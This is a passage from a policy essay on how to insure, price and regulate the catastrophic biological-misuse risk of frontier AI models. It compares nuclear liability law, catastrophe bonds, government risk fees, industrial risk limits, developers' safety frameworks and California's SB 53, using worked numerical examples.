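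Operators owe nothing beyond the second layer. The act commits Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims, but sets no money aside for them. In exchange for the limit, the act makes claims simpler. After a serious release of radiation, victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless, and the operator's cover pays even if a supplier was at fault.

The limit on liability is a subsidy. In an invented example, each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The two layers would pay about $15.5 billion, leaving $84.5 billion for taxpayers and victims. The expected uncovered damage is therefore $845,000 per reactor per year, which the operator does not pay. This lets the operator sell electricity more cheaply than if it bore the whole risk, and gives it less reason to prevent the worst accidents than moderate ones.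 Trout and colleagues note that the programme has so far brought the government a modest net income, but this doesn't disprove the subsidy, because the cost of a rare disaster doesn't appear in the accounts until it happens.

Unlike the limit, the first layer seems to affect how operators behave. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds surcharges to the premium based on what the inspectors find. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers were assuming serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Trout takes this as evidence of good judgment, but it may partly reflect caution. Insurers usually charge extra when they are unsure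 of a risk, and the 1981 study would have counted that as a higher estimate.

The nuclear record also shows how slowly private insurance cover grows. After inflation, the most that insurers will cover has hardly risen since 1957, although they have had nearly 70 years of experience and nuclear insurance has been profitable.

CSIS proposes similar layers for AI, with a federal guarantee above money from insurers and the industry. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million in the first layer and a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars in the second. CSIS prefers this structure to the American terrorism insurance programme, which puts public money behind private insurers and which Trout and colleagues regard as a subsidy in practice. But it warns that AI is a poor fit for a law designed for about a hundred reactors with known locations and one regulator, because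 one faulty model can cause losses at thousands of businesses.

Frontier AI developers, like reactor operators, are few and easy to identify. But while investigators can trace radiation to the plant it came from, they can't tell from a pathogen which model helped to make it. A layered scheme for AI would therefore need a rule for deciding when a model had contributed to a biological attack. If the private layers held $20 billion, they would cover about 0.1% of the losses from a $16 trillion pandemic, leaving nearly all the risk in the part that nobody pays for in advance.

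### Catastrophe bonds

Financial markets have more money than insurers, and they already bear some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the investors' money would go to cover the damage. Otherwise they would get it all back when the bond ended.

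The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year of the money raised. For a risk this new, investors would want an additional four to six times the expected loss, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the money raised each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could raise a total of $350 million to $500 million. The proposal suggests the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

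The trigger, the event that releases the money, would be hard to define for a biological attack. A court judgment against the developer would be accurate but slow, and would require the proof that the widow would struggle to find. A measurable event, such as 10,000 deaths from an engineered virus, would release the money quickly, but would also do so after attacks in which no model played a part. The proposal is to combine the two, so that the money is set aside when the event occurs and a court later decides who gets it. Even a measurable trigger can still be slow. The World Bank's pandemic bonds of 2017 paid out about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in the spring of 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

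A plain catastrophe bond gives the developer no reason to prevent an attack and could weaken the reasons it has, since investors would bear part of the loss. The proposal therefore ties each developer's payments to an independent index of its safety practices. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year by paying 10% instead of 14%. If five developers shared a $5 billion market equally, each would save $40 million a year. That might persuade a company to accept an audit, but not to buy the $300 million safeguard.

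Under the proposal, a failure to sell the bonds would indicate that the risk was higher than developers assumed. But investors might also stay away because they couldn't estimate the risk at all, or because they disliked an investment likely to fail just when their technology shares were collapsing.

### The government as insurer

Only a government could insure against losses of trillions of dollars, and to some extent governments already do. Few people would expect a government to leave the victims of a pandemic without help or let a vital industry collapse, so taxpayers in effect insure developers for free. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes charging developers for this insurance. Before training a sufficiently powerful model, a developer would have to pay the government a fee that reflected the risk of disasters too large for private insurance. Trout also describes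 the fee as a Pigouvian tax, like the charge on factory smoke.

If we assume for simplicity that the developer pays the fee every year, the fee for the $16 trillion disaster, which has a yearly chance of 0.1%, would be $16 billion. The $300 million safeguard would reduce the fee by $1.6 billion, so the developer would buy it. Unlike insurance or a bond, the fee would give the developer the same incentive as society, because it has no upper limit and the developer would pay it without anyone having to win a lawsuit.

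This works only if the government can estimate the risk. Trout proposes surveying independent experts, insurers and developers, and paying them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method pays most for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to put the yearly risk above 1%, and 25% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, respondents then earn the most by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to do so. A developer would still have a strong reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's answers when the government calculates that developer's fee.

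Forecasters can answer honestly and still be wrong or disagree widely. For a disaster that cost $1 trillion, the middle half of forecasts in Parry and colleagues' first survey would give yearly fees from $50 million to $10 billion. The government could set the fee by averaging the forecasts, but developers could reasonably object that the result depended on whom it had asked.

The fee would also have to fall when a developer became more careful. American nuclear operators once paid the government for its guarantee based on each plant's power output, and Trout points out that this gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. He recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. A fee based only on that might lead a developer to train smaller models, but buying the $300 million safeguard would not lower the fee. Trout also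 mentions setting fees for individual developers, which could take filters into account if the government could test them.

Trout would spend much of the income on safety research, adding public money to projects that several developers chose to support. This would help fund research that each company would rather leave to the others.

Even an accurate fee would reflect only the harm to outsiders, not the benefits to them. A $16 billion fee would stop the developer from releasing the earlier model that earns $5 billion a year, even if that model gave outsiders better medicine worth $50 billion a year.

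## How is a risk to society assessed, and who decides how much is acceptable?

A government that charged developers for the risk they create would first have to estimate the harm to everyone exposed, as would a developer that wanted to count that harm before releasing a model. Regulators of polluted land, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have made such estimates for decades, and some have said how often they would tolerate an accident that kills many people. AI has no comparable limit. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each decide for themselves when a model's risk is acceptable, and none of their published frameworks gives a probability of catastrophe at which the company would stop.

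### Starting from the people exposed

An environmental assessor at an old factory site looks for three things: a source of harm, such as solvent in the soil; a pathway, such as groundwater; and receptors, the people or wildlife the solvent could reach. There is a risk only if all three are present, so solvent that never reaches people or wildlife poses none. The assessor then estimates how much solvent each group takes in and how that dose affects them, often with special attention to the most exposed person, such as a child who drinks from a well every day. The estimate does not depend on whether the child's family could win a lawsuit against the factory's owner.

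Murray recommends this approach for AI because it covers several kinds of harm and weights different kinds of evidence differently. It also applies fairly easily to biological misuse.

| | Polluted factory site | Biological misuse of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Solvent in the soil | A model that can help someone make a weapon |
| Pathway | Groundwater that feeds a well | An account or a downloaded copy, an attacker, a laboratory, a release, then infection from person to person |
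| Those exposed | Families who drink from the well | People near the release, then anyone the disease reaches |
| Kinds of harm | Cancer, dead fish, lower house prices | Deaths, lasting illness, lost work and schooling, restrictions on daily life |

An assessor who worked through the right-hand column would see who is most at risk and what could protect them, both of which a company's risk register leaves out. COVID-19 killed old people at far higher rates than young people, and a new disease would probably do the most damage where hospitals and vaccines are scarce, which may be where the developer has few customers. Stocks of masks and vaccines reduce the risk without changing the model.

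Adding the harms together is harder, because a single total needs a price for a death and another for a lost year of school, and people disagree about both. If the assessor bases those prices on what victims would pay to avoid the harm, poor people's lives count for less. The assessor can avoid setting these prices by reporting each harm separately and leaving the trade-off to the decision-maker. The assessor also has to judge how far each piece of evidence applies. The trial with 153 novices is strong evidence of what beginners could do in 2025, but very weak evidence of what an expert could do now.

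The comparison with solvent contamination fails in one respect, because attackers can adapt to safeguards. An attacker who meets a good filter may try a different model, so an assessment of misuse goes out of date faster than one of contamination. Murray draws on cybersecurity rather than environmental work for methods of dealing with an adversary.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance per year that a hazard kills a particular person, such as someone who lives beside a chemical plant. Societal risk is the chance per year of an event that harms many people at once. Two hazards can pose the same individual risk but very different societal risks. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying because of it. That might be because small leaks kill about one person every 100 years, or because an explosion kills all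 1,000 together about once every 100,000 years. Most people would regard the explosion as a different kind of disaster, because it would kill a whole community in a day.

Safety engineers show the difference with a graph called an F–N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, $N$, and the vertical axis is $F(N)$, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least $N$ people. For the leaks, $F(1)$ is 1 in 100 and $F(2)$ is zero. For the explosion, $F(N)$ is 1 in 100,000 for every $N$ up to 1,000. Adding up the heights of the curve gives the expected number of deaths a year,

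$$E = \sum_{N \ge 1} F(N),$$

which is 0.01 in both cases. A regulator can draw a second line on the same graph as a limit, and a plant whose curve rises above it anywhere is too dangerous.

### The British limit for one installation

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gave one point on such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards the risk from a single major industrial installation as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk society had been prepared to accept around the industrial sites of Canvey Island, on the Thames.

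HSE's figure stops at "50 or more". The simplest way to extend it is to make the permitted frequency fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises:

$$F(N) \le \frac{1}{5{,}000}\cdot\frac{50}{N} = \frac{0.01}{N}.$$

| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million a year |

Dutch planners used a steeper line, on which ten times as many deaths require a frequency a hundred times lower. Their guideline for an accident with 100 deaths was 1 in 10 million a year, compared with 1 in 10,000 on the proportional British line. The steeper line reflects a special aversion to large disasters. Someone who thinks 1,000 deaths are equally bad in one accident or in 1,000 separate ones would prefer the proportional line.

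Even the more lenient limit, 1 in 10 million, is far below the risk forecasters expect. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak is 0.2% a year, or 20,000 times the limit. Part of that risk is unrelated to AI. But if much more helpful models added 0.4 percentage points, as in the earlier calculation from these forecasts, and ten developers shared the increase equally, each developer's share would still be 4,000 times the limit.

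The operator of an installation below HSE's limit must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A precaution's worth includes the lives of strangers it would save, so a developer subject to this rule would have to buy the $300 million safeguard described earlier, whatever the chance of a lawsuit.

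### Why the limit transfers only loosely

HSE was thinking of accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people, so setting a limit for 100,000 deaths means extrapolating from its figure by a factor of 2,000. The people at risk from a chemical plant live or work in a known area, and engineers can estimate from records how often tanks and valves fail. But an AI model can contribute to an attack anywhere, and no one can tell from records how often attackers will try or how quickly they will adapt.

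It is also unclear what would count as an installation for AI. HSE's limit applies to each site, so the total risk Britain tolerates rises with the number of sites. If every AI model had its own allowance, a developer could double its total by releasing two models. A limit for each developer would avoid that, but new companies would still add to the public's risk. Only a limit for the whole industry would cap that risk, and someone would then have to divide the limit among competitors.

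A model can also reduce risks that already exist, such as natural pandemics. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people or more, so natural outbreaks of more than 100,000 deaths seem to have a yearly chance of a few percent. If a model helped scientists cut that chance from 3% to 2.9% but raised the yearly chance of an equally deadly attack by 0.01 percentage points, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused. Some safety engineers accept this kind of exchange. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk can be acceptable if it comes with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The developer would need good evidence of the reduction, though, and can usually let the model help vaccine researchers while filters block that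 help for everyone else.

The figure of 1 in 10 million is too uncertain to serve as a legal limit for AI. It is more useful for showing how much more risk AI may be adding than a safety regulator would accept from a factory.

### The American nuclear goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals that mainly concern individual risk. For an average person living near a reactor, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of sudden death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident, so the risk from a reactor accident should be at most 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer. These are goals for the regulator, not legal limits on operators.

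A goal of this kind would allow a surprisingly high chance of a pandemic. Suppose an attack caused a pandemic that killed one American in 1,000, or about 340,000 people. The yearly risk to each person would stay within 5 in 10 million if the chance of the attack were no more than 1 in 2,000 a year. The proportional British line allows at most a 1 in 34 million chance of 340,000 deaths a year, which is 17,000 times lower. The individual measure allows a higher chance because it was designed for people who live near a reactor, whereas a pandemic spreads the same small risk over a whole country.

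The commission also has a goal for society, which is that the risk from nuclear power should be comparable to or less than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity. The goal doesn't specify a number of deaths. An AI model that helps with biology has no equally clear substitute to compare it with, except perhaps other AI models, and that comparison has its own problems.

### How the developers decide now

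Frontier developers define their limits by what a model can do. If tests suggest that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet European and Californian rules, and it overlaps with the company's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

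| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability that calls for stronger safeguards | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using potentially catastrophic weapons | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats |
| Baseline for judging that help | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | A world without generative AI | Tools available in 2021 |
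| Standard for release | Risks that the benefits justify | An "acceptable level" of remaining risk | Remaining risk "within acceptable levels" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group |

None of the three companies states how likely a catastrophe may be before the risk stops being acceptable. OpenAI comes closest to a societal risk criterion, because its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. HSE's criterion also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency as well. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and that it balances safety with innovation.

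Anthropic promises the fullest explanation of the risks it accepts. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that describes the risk each threat still poses after safeguards and explains why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. Where AI could help users with known weapons, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, and it expects to meet that standard itself. But a reader can't tell whether a rise in likelihood from 0.1% to 0.12% a year would be significant. The policy requires an outside review only if either the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, or the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board asks for one. A model's dangerous ability in biology is not enough by itself to require a review.

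Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are a proxy for risk and leave out much of what determines it, such as who is trying to attack. If three times as many people tried to misuse the same model, the risk would triple, but a threshold based only on capability would still require the same safeguards.

The thresholds also become less informative to companies as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest threshold for hacking. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that this model had reached several thresholds either. Treating a threshold as crossed when the tests are unclear is a sensible precaution. But once every new model is treated as having crossed the thresholds, the assessment depends on whether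 the safeguards are good enough, and the frameworks define that only with words like "acceptable".

OpenAI has since tightened its process. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. A board committee can oversee these decisions. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

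### Proposals for a number

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers first set an explicit risk tolerance, then work out which safeguards would meet it. Ideally, the tolerance would be expressed as probability multiplied by severity, per year. Where severity is hard to measure, the tolerance could instead be a maximum probability for a described scenario. One of its examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

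The developer would then choose two kinds of measurement. One stands in for the danger, such as a score on a test of virology skills. The other stands in for the strength of the defences, such as the share of attempts that get past a filter. With the numbers from the earlier calculation, let $n$ be the number of serious attempts a year, $s$ the share that the safeguards stop, and $q$ the chance that an attacker who gets past them succeeds. To keep the yearly risk below a tolerance $T$, the developer needs

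$$n(1-s)\,q \le T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-s \le \frac{T}{nq}.$$

With two attempts a year, a $q$ of 2% and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the safeguards must stop 99.75% of attempts. If a better model raises $q$ to 10%, they must stop 99.95%. So any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. A developer that can't reach the required strength has to pause until it can.

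To meet the scaled British limit of 1 in 10 million, the safeguards could let through only one attempt in 400,000, even with the weaker model. It is hard to imagine a filter that good, or a test that could prove it was. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice they would have to limit what their models can do.

Nobody knows $n$ or $q$ for a biological attack, so any values are guesses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a figure can hide this kind of uncertainty and seem more precise than it is. Campos and colleagues themselves concede that it remains difficult to link test scores to real-world harm. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours, but engineers can test aircraft parts and count flights. Biological attacks are too rare for their frequency to be measured in the same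 way.

Campos and colleagues reply that a developer always has a risk tolerance, whether or not it writes one down. When it decides that a filter is good enough, it accepts the remaining risk. If it refuses to spend $300 million to prevent 100 expected deaths, it values preventing each death at less than $3 million. An explicit figure would let outsiders see and challenge that choice.

This reply is convincing about disclosure, but it doesn't show that a number should settle whether to release a model. No forecast is precise enough to show that a developer is just under a limit, so a developer that wants to release could choose the forecasters whose estimates fall just below its limit, and nobody could prove them wrong. Forecasts are more trustworthy when the gap between the estimate and the limit is larger than the uncertainty. For example, about three quarters of the forecasts for a large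 outbreak were at least 0.005% a year, and even 0.005% is 500 times the scaled British limit.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a compromise in which companies use risk estimates to set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. This would at least give companies a reason to set a threshold at one level rather than another. Researchers have started making such estimates. Ziosi and colleagues report that one group has built nine quantitative models by breaking cyberattacks into steps and estimating how much AI helps at each.

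### When every model adds nothing

A developer can also judge its model by marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other models and sources already allow. This measure is appealing because there is little point in withholding help that attackers can get elsewhere, but if every developer uses it, they can all leave out the same large risk.

Suppose that five developers sell models that offer an attacker exactly the same help. Without any of them, the yearly chance of an attack that causes a $16 trillion disaster is 0.1%. With at least one of them, it is 0.4%. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers use the other four and the chance stays at 0.4%. Each developer can therefore say truthfully that its model adds nothing:

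$$P(\text{all five}) - P(\text{the other four}) = 0.4\% - 0.4\% = 0.$$

But together the five models account for the whole increase:

$$P(\text{all five}) - P(\text{none}) = 0.4\% - 0.1\% = 0.3\%.$$

That increase costs society $48 billion a year in expected losses. Under marginal accounting, five developers each report a share of zero.

One way to divide the total is to average what each model adds across every possible order of arrival. The first to arrive always adds 0.3 percentage points and the rest add nothing. Each model comes first in a fifth of the orders, so its share is 0.06 points, or $9.6 billion a year. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The method somewhat resembles the division of damages by market share in the DES cases.

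Marginal risk is still the right way to judge whether one developer would make anyone safer by withdrawing its model while the others carry on. In this example, withdrawing it would make no one safer. But marginal risk is the wrong measure for deciding what all five developers should do, or how much responsibility each one bears. Real models are also never perfect substitutes, so an attacker with five of them can check one's advice against another's and try five sets of filters.

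The result also depends on the baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers have compared their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If the baseline moves up with every release, total risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. For example, if each new model raises the risk by 10% over the one before, and every developer considers 10% too small to matter, the risk after ten models is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

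When the companies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, they compare it with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, so newer models don't change the comparison. But the baseline can move at the next step, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google says it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models at that step. It reasons that if another model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

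European railways have a comparable rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But a new train usually replaces an old one that already met a public standard, whereas a new AI model is added to those already on the market and may be compared with the least safe of them.

### Relaxing safeguards when a rival does

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may reduce its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

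There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because a filter that blocks honest biologists has a real downside and prevents few attacks if attackers can use an unguarded model instead. But relaxing a safeguard can also reduce the benefit of a competitor's next improvement. Suppose that developer A stops 99% of attempts, developer B stops 50%, and attackers find the weaker of the two, so half of all attempts get through. If A relaxes to 60%, half still get through and A remains more protective than B, so the change looks harmless. But if B then improves its filter to 99%, attackers switch to A and 40% get through, compared with 1% if A had kept its standard. B therefore has much less reason to improve, and neither company gains much by being the first to tighten.

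An open-weight model released without effective safeguards can prolong the problem, because nobody can withdraw it later. Other developers can cite it to justify weaker safeguards of their own for as long as it remains competitive. The least careful release could then set the standard for the whole industry, at least for that model's abilities.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to doing the second on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

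For biology, the change is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its current protections whatever its competitors do. For models that can automate AI research, and only for those, it also promises to delay a model if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or to match its competitors if all of them have strong safety measures. Neither promise covers the most worrying case, in which several competitors are close behind and some are careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

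Anthropic has the strictest procedure for using the marginal risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve. The company must also say so if it believes the total risk from the industry's models is high, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Google attaches no such conditions to its comparison with other models. These procedures usefully make the reasoning visible, but they don't stop five companies from reaching the same conclusion about the same risk.

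### Who consents?

HSE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also set risk limits for people who never individually agreed to them, but both are public bodies that answer to elected governments, and they published their reasoning. In AI, executives whose companies profit from the release decide how much risk is acceptable. The people who might die in an attack have no vote in that decision, and most have no way of learning that it was made.

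Anthropic's trust is a partial exception, because its trustees have less to gain from a release, but the public doesn't choose them. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, and that developers should consult the public until then. Ziosi and colleagues mention panels made up of several groups with an interest in the decision. Such a panel could represent people with different exposures, including those who would lose if a strict limit delayed a new medicine, though not everyone a pandemic might reach.

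The European Union has gone some way towards public control. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. For each serious risk, including chemical and biological weapons, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based at least on what a model can do. It must also explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is appropriate.

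The code also requires a safety margin, which according to Ziosi and colleagues has to allow for tests that underestimate a model, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that users get around. They found that developers often leave this margin out. If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead, and if necessary restrict the model, hold it back or withdraw it from the market. It must also give its reasons in a report to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators.

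These rules would prevent a company from deciding what is acceptable only after seeing a model's test results, but they don't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. A signatory chooses its own criteria and may express its estimate as a probability or as a word such as "moderate". It must state whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to proceed, but it does not have to give them any. The AI Office can challenge criteria it finds inadequate, which gives Europeans an indirect say. Most of the people a pandemic could kill live outside the EU and have no comparable body to act for them.

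## What can governments do about harm that developers would not bear?

Governments can tax developers for the risk they create, regulate them, or pay for defences that protect the public whichever model an attacker uses. For biological misuse, safety rules should work better than the threat of lawsuits, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic and victims would struggle to prove their case. However, most of the American rules in force or about to take effect in December 2026 make developers publish their safety plans and let them decide what the plans contain. Public defences such as DNA screening may prevent more harm for the money, but governments have been slow to require some of them and have cut others.

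### Lawsuits after the harm or rules before it

A safety regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, while courts act afterward. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares the two approaches using four tests: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that society mostly chooses sensibly, leaving typical accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

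The case for regulating biological misuse is stronger because a developer might be unable to pay for the harm or might never be sued. A pandemic could cost $16 trillion, more than any developer owns, and the widow in the earlier example might never learn which model the attacker used, so she would not know whom to sue. A regulator can enforce a rule even when the developer could not pay for the harm and nobody could trace the harm to its model.

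Liability often costs less to administer than regulation, because courts have nothing to do until harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. But Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, collecting $1 trillion after a disaster with a yearly chance of 0.1% would have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, or $100 million if victims won only one time in ten. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. A serious regulator would need much more than that, but probably less than $1 billion a year, because there are few frontier developers to watch.

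The best argument for liability is that developers know more about their products than outsiders do. A developer can see what its customers ask, test its filters every day and work out what a safeguard costs, so a rule written by outsiders may require the wrong precaution. But governments know some things that developers don't, such as what their intelligence agencies have learned about people trying to make weapons.

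### How much does a regulator's ignorance matter?

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how to weigh a regulator's limited knowledge against the weaknesses of lawsuits. In the model, a regulator can't tell dangerous companies from safer ones, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average risk. Liability lets each company respond to its own risk, but companies take too little care if they couldn't pay for the harm they cause or might not be sued.

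Suppose a developer that spends $x$ million dollars a year on care has a $0.1/x$ chance of disaster each year. Spending $100 million gives a 0.1% chance, and doubling the spending halves the chance. One developer's model could do $16 trillion of harm and another's $1 trillion. Each company can pay at most $1 trillion and has a 10% chance of losing in court. The total of care and expected harm, $x + 0.1h/x$ with the harm $h$ in millions of dollars, is smallest when $x=\sqrt{0.1\,h}$. The regulator uses the average harm, $8.5 trillion, for both companies.

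| | More dangerous developer spends | Less dangerous developer spends | Total yearly cost to society, including expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $1,265 million | $316 million | $3.2 billion |
| One standard for both | $922 million | $922 million | $3.7 billion |
| Liability alone | $100 million | $100 million | $17.2 billion |

The single standard makes one company spend too much and the other too little, but it comes close to the best result. The regulator could also badly misjudge the right level and still improve on liability alone, because in this example any standard between $100 million and $8.5 billion costs society less.

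Shavell proves that combining liability with a safety standard is best when liability is strong enough to make some companies do more than the standard requires. Liability is too weak for that here, because the more dangerous developer would exceed the standard only if it expected to pay more than $8.5 trillion after a disaster. Liability would still be useful alongside the standard for smaller attacks, where the largest developers could pay for the damage.

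The model assumes that the regulator can observe care and that money spent on care reduces the risk. A company could meet a spending rule by paying for a useless filter, so a real standard would have to specify what the filter must achieve, and someone would have to test whether it does.

### What would a tax charge for?

A tax, like the government fee that Trout proposes, would let developers decide how to reduce their risk. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen argue that a corrective tax should charge for something verifiable that closely tracks the harm and that the taxpayer can reduce. But for biological misuse, nothing obvious meets all these conditions.

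| What the tax charges for | How easily officials can measure it | Effect of the $300 million safeguard on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Fairly easily | Slight increase, because filters use computing power |
| Revenue | Easily | None, if sales stay the same |
| Assessed risk | With great difficulty | A cut of $1.6 billion a year, if the assessment is right |

A tax on computing power would make Anthropic's biology filters more expensive, which already account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Faivre and Cen see a similar problem with taxing training. Companies that adapt another developer's model might use it as it is to avoid the tax, even when further training would improve it, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. A tax on computing power or revenue could still reduce the risk somewhat by slowing the growth of the whole industry,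 but it would slow useful work as well as dangerous work.

The government could correct this with a tax credit. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion owes a 2% tax, or $400 million, and gets $350 million back if outside testers find its filters effective. The developer gains $50 million by buying the $300 million safeguard. But because the tax now depends on the tests, a developer might tune its filters to pass them without stopping a determined attacker. The tax also resembles a safety standard, except that companies can pay the full tax instead of meeting it.

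Faivre and Cen regard taxes as a supplement to regulation and warn that corrective taxes work badly when officials can't estimate the harm. The case for a tax meant to raise money is stronger, because its rate doesn't have to match the harm. Congress can also pass many tax measures with a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

The taxes now under discussion have other aims. Virginia lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed starting a public wealth fund with a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in shares. Neither tax would give a developer a reason to improve its biology filters.

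### State laws that make developers publish

Safety laws can require developers to disclose information to the public, require them to let others verify their claims, or forbid them to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

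California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition counts harm to strangers in full, whether or not the developer would pay for it.

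It also leaves out information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Because other foundation models don't count as sources, the five developers in the earlier example could not each report that their models add nothing.

SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of catastrophic risk for releasing a model. A company can also weaken its safety framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because companies must keep their promises until they change them, the law could encourage them to promise less.

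A developer that finds a "critical safety incident" must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty has gaps that matter for biology. The theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that catches a customer planning an attack doesn't clearly have to tell the state, because the relevant category of incident requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialised. Such near misses would be among the best evidence of how many people are attempting attacks, which nobody knows.

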